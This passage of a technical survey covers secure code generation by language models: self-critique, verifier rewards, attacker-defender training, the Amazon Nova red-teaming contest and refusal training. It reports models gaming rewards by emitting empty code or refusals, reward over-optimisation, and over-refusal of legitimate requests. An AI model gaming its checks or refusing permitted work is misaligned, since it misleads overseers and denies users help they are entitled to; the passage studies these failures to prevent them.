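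The critics can search the web and run code to check their claims. They discuss the program before it runs, in case it would delete files, and again afterwards. INDICT repeats the process up to five times. Le and colleagues report that code quality improved by about 10 percentage points for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

INDICT does not change the model's weights, so the model is no more likely to write safe code for the next request, and the whole discussion has to be run again. Fine-tuning the model on the revised programs would make the method similar to the first stage of Constitutional AI.

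Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) show in *PRECEPT* that models retain little from a correction. They tested three coding agents, programs that let a language model edit files and run tests. Each agent wrote a working but vulnerable program, saw the security tests it had failed, and tried to fix the code. The agents succeeded 85.7% of the time. But when they met a task with the same type of weakness in a new session, they introduced that weakness in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% without the earlier correction.

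Guo and colleagues also tried giving the agents written guidance. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes 218 principles of secure coding, which made little difference:

| Guidance in the prompt | Attempts that introduced the weakness (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3 |
| All 218 OWASP principles | 24.2 |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3 |
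| Relevant principle, restated for this class of code | 16.7 |
| Instructions written for this task | 6.9 |

The small improvements from the first three kinds of guidance could be due to chance. A principle such as "validate all input" is correct, but the agent must still work out which input matters in a particular program. Instructions for a single task work far better, but only someone who already knows about the flaw can write them.

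PRECEPT is designed to produce principles at the level in between. It starts with published principles and rewrites them after an agent fails, so that each one specifies a class of code, what must be true of that code, and what the code must still allow. The agent then runs the tasks again, and PRECEPT keeps a new wording only if the resulting code is more secure without a significant loss of working programs.

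On unfamiliar groups of tasks in the SeCodePLT benchmark, 97.1–98.5% of the agents' working programs were secure with the evolved principles, compared with 79.7–81.9% without them. The share of programs that were both functional and secure rose by 8.9 to 11.6 percentage points. In the earlier experiment with new sessions, the weakness reappeared in 11.5% of attempts instead of 26.7%. All of the learning is in a text file that developers can read, edit or give to another agent. However, the agent must read the file for every task, and PRECEPT can improve it only with tasks that have security tests.

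More specific rules do not necessarily make better training data. When Wang and colleagues told QwQ which CWEs were relevant to a task, it wrote more secure code than with any other prompt. But training on the reasoning it produced with that prompt worked much less well than training on SecPI's usual data. QwQ had treated the supplied CWEs as requirements, so its reasoning did not include how to identify them, which the trained model has to do by itself.

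This could be a weakness in PurpCode's rule learning, which also puts specific hints in the prompt and later removes them. But PurpCode tells the model to analyse the request before answering, and its reinforcement learning gives the model practice without hints. Wang and colleagues compared the prompts on only one model and one benchmark, so the problem may not apply to PurpCode.

### Does a critic share the author's blind spots?

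Self-critique can fail because a model that overlooks a flaw while writing code may also overlook it while reviewing. If it does, training treats the flawed program as an example of good code and makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested this with flaws they could prove. Their tool, COBALT, uses the Z3 solver to look for an input that triggers a flaw in a program. A typical case is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n four-byte integers. If the program calculates the size with 32 bits and n is 1,073,741,825, the result is too large and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes for more than a billion integers, and writing them overwrites other memory.

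Blain and Noiseux asked five models to look for vulnerabilities in programs each had written itself, 89 in total, all with proven flaws. The models flagged 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o flagged 12 of 18. Models often recognise mistakes they have just made, which helps explain why critique and revision can produce better training data than the first answer.

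A general instruction to write secure code had much less effect, lowering the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% on the 50 prompts in this part of the study. Reviewing a finished program may be easier because the model can examine a particular calculation instead of anticipating every possible mistake.

The 78.7% figure probably overstates how well self-review works. The models saw only vulnerable programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. In training, such a critic would send secure code for unnecessary revision, which could break it. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could repair the flaws. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, so a replication by another team would make the result more convincing.

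A critic must also repair the flaws it finds. In the HexaCoder experiment, giving GPT-4 an analyser's report and a hint roughly doubled its repair rate. Other models had written the flawed programs, so a critic evidently benefits from outside information even when the code isn't its own.

Using a different model as the critic can help, but the two models may have learned the same bad coding practices from the same public code. A pipeline may also use one model as both writer and critic. In AlquistCoder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote many of the requests and conversations and also judged the easier examples, so it may have approved some of its own mistakes.

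An analyser makes different mistakes from a language model, but it also misses flaws. Six industry tools together caught only 2 of the 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux had proved in this set, far fewer than the models caught in their own code. Many of these flaws depend on arithmetic, which Z3 handles well and most analysers handle badly, so the comparison puts analysers at a disadvantage and may not represent ordinary programs. For such flaws, a clean scan and a favourable review from the model can both be wrong, but running the program with n set to 1,073,741,825 can expose the error.

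## Can automatic checks serve as the reward?

In the methods so far, automatic checks have mostly been used to select training examples. In reinforcement learning, an automatic check, or verifier, replaces the reward model and scores new answers throughout training. This needs no example answers, but the model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

### How group-relative policy optimisation works

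Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict how much reward the model will earn, and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without this network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same request:

1. The model writes several answers to one request.
2. The verifier gives each answer a score, r.
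3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

For answer i in a group of n, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … rₙ)) / std(r₁ … rₙ)

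To keep one batch from changing the model too much, PPO and GRPO both limit the effect on each token. They increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2, for example, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

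### Why PurpCode gives refusals 0.8

Liu and colleagues use GRPO in PurpCode's second stage, after rule learning. This stage uses about 143,000 requests: 78,000 for secure coding, 46,000 ordinary programming problems, 11,000 basic questions about security and 8,000 malicious requests. The verifiers used in rule learning also check the answers in this stage.

At first, an answer scored 1 if it passed every check and 0 if it failed any. On secure-coding tasks, the model learned to write no code, because an analyser can't find a flaw in an answer that contains no program. Suppose the model's four answers are a secure program, a refusal and two vulnerable programs. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the refusal as much as the secure program. Refusing is also more reliable, because a refusal always passes, while the next program might contain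 a flaw.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave secure code 1, a refusal without code 0.8, and vulnerable code 0. The same four answers now score 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the advantages are about 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. The refusal is still reinforced, but less than the secure program. Reinforcing refusals is partly intentional, because some requests are for insecure code and a refusal is better than a vulnerable program.

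As the model improves, a group might contain three secure programs and one refusal, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the secure programs get advantages of 0.58 and the refusal gets −1.73. The refusal still scores 0.8, but training now lowers its probability more strongly than it lowered the probability of the vulnerable programs in the first group.

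In this second group, the refusal would get −1.73 even if it scored 0.1 or 0.99 instead of 0.8, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap when there are only two different scores. The exact score matters when the group contains all three kinds of answer.

This reward can still teach the model to give up on difficult but legitimate tasks. If the model refuses once and fails three times to write a secure program, the refusal might score 0.8 and the failed attempts 0. The refusal then gets an advantage of 1.73, so training makes refusals more likely. If the model refuses all four times, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from the request.

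Groups with identical scores also waste computing time. An earlier method, DAPO, keeps drawing batches until it has enough groups with mixed scores, then discards any surplus. Liu and colleagues instead adjusted the size of the next batch. If they wanted 64 useful requests and half of the last batch was useful, they drew 128. This cut the average time per update from 694 to 611 seconds. Because CodeGuru is slow to start, they also sent it many programs at once, which let them check thousands in less than a minute.

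The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Test | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code on CyberSecEval | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Secure code on CodeLMSec | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Secure code against university attackers | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| Working and secure code on CWEval (Python) | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Legitimate security requests answered | 93.9 | 97.9 |

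The model did not resort to refusing, but the share of its CWEval programs that were both working and secure stayed the same. One likely reason is that the reward for secure-coding tasks requires only that the answer contain code and that CodeGuru find no flaw in it. The tests that check whether code works apply to other requests.

### Combining an analyser with tests

Researchers knew about the risk of empty answers before PurpCode. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) warned that a model penalised for compiler errors could "cheat" by ending the program immediately. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model rewarded only for clean analyser reports produced empty code or comments.

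Their method, REAL, adds tests to the reward:

r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function

Here, r_quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and r_function is the share of tests the program passes. A program that doesn't run gets −1. If α is 0.5, a clean program that passes three of four tests scores 0.875. The tests make empty code less attractive, but a clean program that runs and passes none of them still scores 0.5, the same as a vulnerable program that passes them all.

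Yao and colleagues wrote their own analyser, which covers 18 CWEs and looks mainly for paths from a user's input to a sensitive operation. They designed it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, so that the model would learn to write code whose safety is easy to establish.

REAL trains three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, it beat every method it was compared with on two security benchmarks that also required working code. At 0.5 billion, supervised fine-tuning on secure solutions did slightly better on one of the benchmarks. But, as with SafeCoder, the analyser that guided the training also graded the code's security.

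Tests can also give too little guidance. If all of a model's programs fail every test, a program that lacks only a print statement scores the same as nonsense. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) addresses this with partial credit. A program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 depending on how many tests it passes. This functional score makes up 60% of the reward, and a score based on Bandit's findings makes up the other 40%.

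In a pilot with 20 prompts per model, the best version wrote valid Python for 60% of prompts, compared with 45% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Its code passed at least one test on one prompt (5%). Two other versions trained with PPO wrote less valid Python than the model they started from. Bandit found no problems in any of the outputs, so the pilot did not test the security term.

Many of these "clean" outputs were not valid programs. More than half of the supervised model's answers had syntax errors, yet all of them got full marks for security. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which concerns general code quality, avoids this by computing its analyser score only if the answer contains code that parses.

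### Training a model to detect vulnerabilities

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* introduces SecCoderX, which uses a trained detector instead of an analyser. The paper argues that analysers cover too few weaknesses, run too slowly, and often need a complete program that compiles, while many training tasks ask for a single function. PurpCode's batching suggests that speed is a smaller problem for some tools, but the objections about coverage and complete programs remain.

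The detector is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned first to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning about vulnerable programs, then with GRPO on labelled examples. During SecCoderX training, it doesn't have to look for every possible flaw, because each synthetic task was written to provoke a particular CWE and the detector receives that CWE along with the code.

Even so, it makes many mistakes. On average across four test sets, it caught 81.2% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59.4% of its warnings were correct. About the same share of GPT-4.1's warnings were correct, but it caught fewer of the vulnerable programs.

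SecCoderX has no tests for its synthetic tasks, so it uses the original model's answer as a reference. The reward has four parts:

- r_vul is 2 if the detector considers the program secure and 0 otherwise.
- r_len is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the reference. It is −0.5 for somewhat larger cuts and −2 for anything more extreme.
- r_ast measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1, ignoring the names of variables.
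- r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the right format.

The total is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

For example, suppose the reference is vulnerable and the model repairs it with a small change, so that r_ast is 0.8. The reward is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. If the model repeats the vulnerable program, the reward is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. If it returns an empty program with r_ast at 0, the reward is 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so deleting everything earns less than leaving the flaw in place.

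The researchers scored each program on how well it did its job, counting insecure programs as zero. The average score across two benchmarks rose from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with similar gains for the 3-billion-parameter version and a smaller gain for CodeLlama-7B. However, one of the benchmarks had no tests to run, so a language model judged whether the programs did their job.

The structure term may not be worth including. Without it, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs worked less well but were secure more often, and the combined score rose by half a point. Similarity to the original program is an imperfect substitute for tests, since the original may be broken and fixing some flaws requires a substantial redesign.

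In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) built a detector that scores a program one step at a time. A step is usually a block of code between blank lines. They labelled the training data by comparing vulnerable programs with their repaired versions. A block that the repair changed counts as vulnerable, and the other blocks normally count as secure. Each block's score is the probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable.

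The overall score gives much more weight to risky blocks. With the formula's temperature set to 1, for example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7 combine to −0.24, while their simple average is 0.33. Yu and colleagues used the detector to find vulnerabilities and to choose between possible continuations as a model wrote. They also proposed using it as a reward for reinforcement learning, and another team later tried this.

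### Rewarding individual tokens

GRPO as described above gives every token in an answer the same advantage, although a vulnerability may depend on only a few of them. LPO, the localised form of preference optimisation, dealt with this problem with a mask. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve it through the reward instead.

After the model writes a program, a teacher model picks out the tokens that make the program secure, and each of these tokens gets a fixed bonus. The teacher then looks for vulnerabilities. If it finds any, it sets a penalty based on their number and severity, and the algorithm divides the penalty equally among all the tokens. PPO combines these rewards with the score from an ordinary reward model.

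For example, if a penalty of −2 is spread evenly over a 200-token program, each token loses 0.01. With a bonus of 0.1, a token in a correct bounds check still gets a positive security reward, even though another part of the program is vulnerable. The penalty is less precise than the bonus, however, because the token that caused the flaw loses no more than a token in a harmless import.

Quan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to find and repair vulnerabilities, and then used reinforcement learning on secure coding tasks. The figures are percentages, and CWEval here covers C and C++:

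| Training | CWEval: working and secure | CodeLMSec: secure | CyberSecEval: secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary PPO | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and PPO with token-level rewards | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

Ordinary PPO made the fine-tuned model slightly worse, while token-level rewards improved it on all three tests. But this doesn't show that the gain came from rewarding individual tokens, because removing those rewards also removed the teacher's judgement of whether the program was vulnerable. A fairer comparison would give ordinary PPO the same judgement as a single score for the whole program.

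The method also depends on the teacher's knowledge of security. If the teacher approves an inadequate check, training reinforces the tokens in that check. Quan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that their experiments focus on C and C++.

### Attacking the program and recording what happens

An analyser or a trained detector predicts what a program might do. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, instead run the program and look for a visible security failure. (This is a different team from the one behind INDICT.) Their system, FALCON, works in four steps:

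1. An attacker model writes probes, short scripts that call the program with hostile inputs. It does not say what the correct result would be.
2. FALCON rejects any probe that replaces the code it is supposed to test or performs the forbidden action itself.
3. The remaining probes run in an isolated environment, which records outputs, errors and sensitive operations.
4. A verifier reads this record, called a trace. It looks first for crashes and then for 21 known signs of a successful attack. A language model can judge any traces that remain unclear.

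For example, a probe might place a file containing marked text outside the folder a program is allowed to read. If that text appears in the program's output, the trace proves that the program has a path traversal flaw.

The second step is necessary because an attacker model can produce false evidence. In an experiment with coding agents, FALCON rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes.

For reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues left out the language-model judge. A program gets a security reward of 0 only if a crash or one of the 21 signs shows a successful attack. It gets 1 in every other case, including when no probe produces usable evidence. They chose this rule because repeated false alarms could teach the model to write overly defensive code that doesn't work. The rule also gives a reward of 1 to programs whose flaws go undetected.

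### When the reward rises and the code gets worse

In October 2026, Le and colleagues compared FALCON with the REAL analyser and the SecCodePRM detector. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B with GRPO on 655 tasks from Yao and colleagues' dataset, with eight answers per request. Half of the reward was the share of ordinary tests that the program passed. The other half was a security reward from either one method or the average of two, which made six security rewards in total. They trained each model three times with each reward.

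They then measured the functional-and-secure rate on 164 tasks kept out of training, using the benchmark's own tests, which none of the rewards had used:

| Security reward | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0 | 77.3 |

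Every model's training reward rose steadily. But when the 3B model was trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its results on the held-out tasks eventually declined while the reward kept rising, which is reward over-optimisation. Someone watching only the training reward would have kept training past the point where the model performed best.

Averaging the rewards from REAL and SecCodePRM, both unreliable, worked about as well as using REAL alone. Adding FALCON to either one worked much better, probably because a successful attack lowered the reward even when the analyser or detector found no flaws. These combinations also beat FALCON alone, so REAL and SecCodePRM evidently provided useful information about flaws that the probes missed.

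The held-out tests may favour FALCON somewhat, because they check security by running the program, as FALCON does. If REAL removed a flaw that no test triggers, its score would not improve. The experiment also covers only two sizes of one model, on tasks from a single benchmark.

The same pattern appeared without any training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write programs for the CWEval benchmark and revise them over five rounds with different kinds of feedback. The table shows how many percentage points each measure changed between the first and last round:

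| Source of feedback | Programs it considered secure | Functional-and-secure rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacker model writing its own tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The language model judged programs more and more favorably even though they had not improved overall. The attacker model had to determine the correct result of every test, and its mistakes could lead GPT-5.4-mini to change working code.

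### How accurate is FALCON's verifier?

Le and colleagues also tested the verifier separately, on programs and attack inputs from CWEval for which the correct verdict was known. The figures are percentages:

| Method | Vulnerable cases caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON without a language model | 97.4 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
| FALCON with GPT-5-mini | 99.8 | 2.7 | 98.7 |
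| GPT-5.2 reading the trace | 99.8 | 23.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72.0 | 50.4 | 61.2 |
| CodeQL | 33.6 | 18.0 | 56.7 |

GPT-5.2 was much more accurate when given the trace than when given the code. Judging code requires predicting everything the program might do, while a trace shows what it did in one case. The version of FALCON used for training was almost as accurate as the full system and didn't need a language model to reach a verdict.

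However, the benchmark supplied the attack inputs, so these results are only weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities FALCON would find by itself. When GPT-5.4 had to write the probes, it exposed a flaw in 20.2% of tasks with one probe and in 40.3% with 10 to 20. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, never exceeded 16.8%. Some of the programs were presumably secure, so 100% was not possible, but the results show that an attacker misses many flaws when it is weak or has few attempts.

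This matters for the training experiment, in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the probes only once, after reading the original model's solutions. Writing new ones at every step would have taken too much compute. A model could learn to resist these particular probes while remaining vulnerable to others. Le and colleagues list this among FALCON's limitations, along with its handwritten detection rules and the compute needed to run programs. They suggest replacing the probes periodically during training.

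### Training attackers and defenders together

A more ambitious solution is to train the attacker too. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that review code rather than write it. The attackers edit real applications and sometimes hide a weakness, and the defenders try to tell which edits are vulnerable.

Before training, the researchers chose the types of weakness and confirmed places in each application where they could occur, so the attackers learn only to conceal the weaknesses. After each edit, an automatic check builds the application in an isolated container, runs its tests, confirms that the edit completes the assigned programming task, and tries a known exploit. The exploit must succeed if the attacker was supposed to add a weakness and fail if it was supposed to make a harmless change. An edit that fails any part of this check receives no reward.

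In the version that reviews individual changes, the attacker earns 1 minus the defenders' average confidence in the correct verdict for an edit that passes. For example, if four defenders assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to the correct verdict, the average is 0.6 and the attacker earns 0.4. Defenders earn more for being confident and correct, and are penalized for false alarms.

Running the exploit prevents the attackers from earning rewards for code that only looks dangerous. In a sample of 600 edits, static checks flagged 18.3% of the edits that could not be exploited and missed 4.6% of those that could.

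A single attacker and defender tend to settle into one strategy and stop learning, so Pahwa and colleagues train four of each. All eight share one underlying model, but each has its own small set of extra weights. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replace the weakest with an altered copy of a stronger one or a mixture of two others.

This method compares answers from different models on the same side, whereas GRPO compares several answers from one model. For example, two attackers get the same task and face the same defenders. If they earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, their advantages are 0.6 and −0.6 before the algorithm rescales them across the batch. The task's difficulty cancels out because it affects both attackers.

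The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable edits that a defender flags and the share of safe edits that it accepts. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 could not change its weights but could update a library of written skills:

| Defender | Application used in training (%) | Four new applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without training | 61.4 | 55.9 |
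| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.0 | 59.3 |
| One attacker and one defender | 81.0 | 61.4 |
| Populations of four | 87.0 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.2 | 60.4 |

The improvement depended on attackers that kept learning. When the attackers stayed fixed, the defender reached only 60.8% on the new applications. Comparing different models on the same task also did 2.4 points better than comparing two answers from one model, with the same number of edits to check.

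However, most of the benefit did not carry over to new software. The defender scored 25.6 points higher than its untrained version on the application used in training, but only 8.9 points higher on the others. In a harder test, finding known vulnerabilities in whole projects, a 9-billion-parameter model found 23 of 172, but only 1 of the 31 hardest. It had found 7 without training and 10 after supervised fine-tuning.

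False alarms would also be a problem in practice. At one setting, the defender catches 84% of the vulnerable edits in the training application and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 edits are vulnerable, it raises 42 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 are vulnerable, fewer than one alarm in twelve is correct. The method can't teach a defender to recognise types of weakness that the researchers have no exploit for.

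Pahwa and colleagues used the same algorithm to train a guard that blocks harmful requests to a chatbot. It cut the share of successful attacks from 36.0% to 4.6%, while an existing guard, WildGuard, cut it to 8.9%. But running a program can't prove that a request or an answer is harmful, so they had to use a classifier for the reward, and the guard may learn the classifier's mistakes.

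## How does a model learn to refuse malicious requests but not ordinary ones?

A working exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but no test of a program can prove that the person who asked for it means harm. For example, a script that encrypts every file in a folder and deletes the originals could be part of a backup system or of ransomware, which is used to lock people's files and extort money. The code could be identical in both cases, so an analyser would produce the same report. Only the purpose differs, and often the only evidence of that is what the user chooses to say.

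Developers write a policy that describes what help is unacceptable, and a judging model checks each answer against it. In effect, the policy and the judge determine what counts as safe in training and testing.

### What the judging model looks for

Liu and colleagues wrote a rubric for PurpCode that checks whether an answer contains malicious code and whether it contains an explanation detailed enough for someone to carry out an attack. Instructions for running a phishing campaign count as malicious assistance, but a general account of how phishing works does not. A harmful answer still counts as malicious if it includes the disclaimer "for educational purposes only."

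The judge evaluates only the model's answers, not the user's messages. This reduces guesswork about intent but doesn't eliminate it. For example, the rubric forbids bypassing security measures without authorisation. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, has authorisation, but the judge cannot check that. The rubric also lists working exploit code as a violation, so a model that gives the tester the exploit code she needs for her job would probably fail.

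Changing the rubric can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. CyberSecEval, which tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, comes with its own judge. Liu and colleagues found this judge too strict because it often flagged general explanations that no attacker could act on. They reasonably used their own judge instead, but their scores can't be compared with those from the original judge.

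Measuring over-refusal also requires a judge. PurpCode uses one that sorts answers to legitimate questions into four groups: refusal, irrelevant, unsafe and appropriate. Everything except an appropriate answer counts as over-refusal, so the measure also includes irrelevant answers.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Fixed lists of malicious prompts soon become easy for models trained on similar ones. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024–2025 competition that used live opponents instead. Five university teams built automated attackers, and five others built safe coding assistants.

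In each of the three tournaments, an attacking team could probe a model in 200 conversations and then submit up to 200 new conversations, with at most five turns per conversation. Attackers scored by getting either vulnerable code or malicious assistance, so defenders had to guard against both. Eight teams reached the final, four on each side, according to CTU's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

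The contest versions of PurpCode, AlquistCoder and the Virginia Tech system all had about 8 billion parameters, so differences between them came mainly from their training and design. Virginia Tech's final system ran only language models when it answered a request. CodeGuru helped prepare the training data but did not check the system's answers.

The attackers adapted during the contest. Zeng and colleagues found that direct malicious requests were common in the second tournament, while attackers relied more on subtle approaches in later practice rounds. A fixed benchmark from the start of the contest would not have reflected this change. However, the attackers were trying to break the contest's rules as CodeGuru and a judging model applied them, so they had little reason to look for harms those checks would miss.

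Amazon has since run a second year of the challenge, this time on coding agents. Its *Call for Proposals* kept the format of five attacking teams against five defending teams.

### Harmful requests and their harmless versions

The Virginia Tech team built its refusal data for this contest. The team's final training set contains 16,695 malicious examples, 55,374 examples of ordinary usefulness and the 45,239 vulnerability examples described earlier, so malicious requests make up about 14% of the total.

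To cover a range of attacks, Zeng and colleagues used MITRE's list of 83 techniques for attacking industrial control systems, such as suppressing an alarm, to produce 3,320 direct requests, an average of 40 per technique. The list is an odd choice for a general coding assistant, since most of its users will never work with factory equipment. Another 336 direct requests came from tournament results. The other 13,039 malicious examples, 78% of the total, involve disguise or manipulation.

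A model that saw only these examples might learn to refuse anything that mentions ransomware. The team therefore had a language model turn malicious requests into legitimate ones with the smallest possible change, keeping the sentence structure the same. For example, a request for a ransomware attack in Python became a request for an educational account of how such an attack might work and how to reduce the risk. The model being trained should refuse the first request and answer the second, and it cannot tell them apart by topic alone because they are so similar.

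The usefulness data includes 5,469 synthetic examples that correct over-refusal in this way, paired with attack attempts, and 1,660 more that Amazon supplied. Most of the rest are ordinary programming tasks.

With this method, a model might learn that the word "educational" makes a request acceptable, when it should learn that explaining a defence is less dangerous than providing a working attack. PurpCode avoids this with a rubric based on what the answer contains, regardless of such labels.

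The table shows how successive versions of the Virginia Tech system performed, in percent. In the last row, each conversation contains malicious requests but ends with a harmless one:

| Test | Original model | First version | Second version | Second version with DPO | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct malicious requests answered with code | 77.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Malicious conversations in which a judging model found a failure | 72.0 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 21.0 |
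| Harmless final requests answered | 98.3 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 76.3 | 96.6 |

The second version refused almost all direct malicious requests, but it also refused about four in ten harmless requests that followed malicious ones. The team made another policy decision by counting these refusals as mistakes, since some developers might want that caution when the user has just asked for malware. The final system recovered almost all of the lost usefulness, but it had both new data and a new design, so we cannot tell from the table how much the paired requests contributed.

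The failure rate also depends on the scoring method. For direct requests, the researchers counted any answer with a block of Python code as a failure. This rule counts harmless code as a failure and misses harmful instructions in plain English. When they applied it to the malicious conversations, the second version failed 62.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when the judging model scored the answers.

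### Why the team used two models

Zeng and colleagues found that training a model to write secure code could weaken its refusals, and that training it to refuse could make its code less secure. One likely reason is that the two kinds of data teach opposite responses to similar conversations. In both, the user often tries to manipulate the model, but the right response is a secure program in the secure-coding data and a response with no program in the refusal data.

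The team therefore trained two models on the same data: a secure-coding model, with extra copies of the vulnerability examples, and a refusal model, with extra copies of the malicious ones. The refusal model receives each request first and generates up to 100 tokens. If these include a word such as "sorry", "cannot" or "unable", the system sends a standard refusal. Otherwise, it discards the tokens and passes the original request to the secure-coding model, which generates the answer the user sees.

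This method is simple and takes little computation, but it can mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal. For example, a correct explanation of Python might begin, "You cannot change a tuple after creating it." The final system solved 73.8% of the problems in HumanEval, down from 87.8% for the second version. Stopping ordinary answers by mistake could explain part of the drop, although the models' training had also changed.

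The team did not report separate scores for the two models, so the size of the conflict is unclear. ProSec, which trains only on secure coding, also weakened refusals on one of the two tests in the PurpCode comparison. PurpCode trains one model on both behaviours, and its results suggest that the conflict can be avoided.

### PurpCode-32B and the models of 2025

Liu and colleagues compared PurpCode-32B with five reasoning models, giving all of them the same written safety instructions. The figures are percentages, and higher is better:

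| Test | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | PurpCode-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses: CyberSecEval cyberattack requests | 98.3 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Safe responses: contest attacks | 93.9 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 91.8 | 98.2 |
| Answered: legitimate security requests | 77.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Answered with secure code: XSCode | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 84.7 | 93.5 |
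| Answered: XSTest | 94.4 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| Answered: PHTest | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 98.6 |

The first test is too easy to separate the models. The contest attacks are more informative, and PurpCode-32B did best on them even though the attackers had designed them to defeat its 8-billion-parameter version. However, PurpCode had been trained against the same rubric used to decide which responses were safe, although a smaller judge applied it during training. The other models had not, and their developers might define a safe response differently.

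PurpCode-32B was also weaker in long conversations in which a simulated attacker adapted to the model's replies. It responded safely 87.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because their reinforcement learning used only single requests.

The over-refusal results are good but less clear-cut. PurpCode-32B came third on 750 legitimate security requests from CyberSecEval, which ask for code that could look malicious. Reinforcement learning reversed the drop that followed rule learning. (SafeCoder's training cut the share of these requests that a 14-billion-parameter model answered from 90.1% to 26.3%.) On XSTest and PHTest, which cover harmless requests on general topics, PurpCode-32B led Claude Sonnet 4 by less than half a percentage point each.

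PurpCode-32B's clearest lead was on XSCode, which Liu and colleagues built because existing tests did not cover over-refusal in ordinary secure coding. They generated about 5,000 short programming requests containing words from CWE entries. For example, a request might mention "injection" because it concerns dependency injection, a harmless way of organising a program. They used a language model to remove requests that sounded unnatural or implied a preference for secure or insecure code. The graduate students mentioned earlier then picked the final 589 by hand, averaging about half a minute per candidate.

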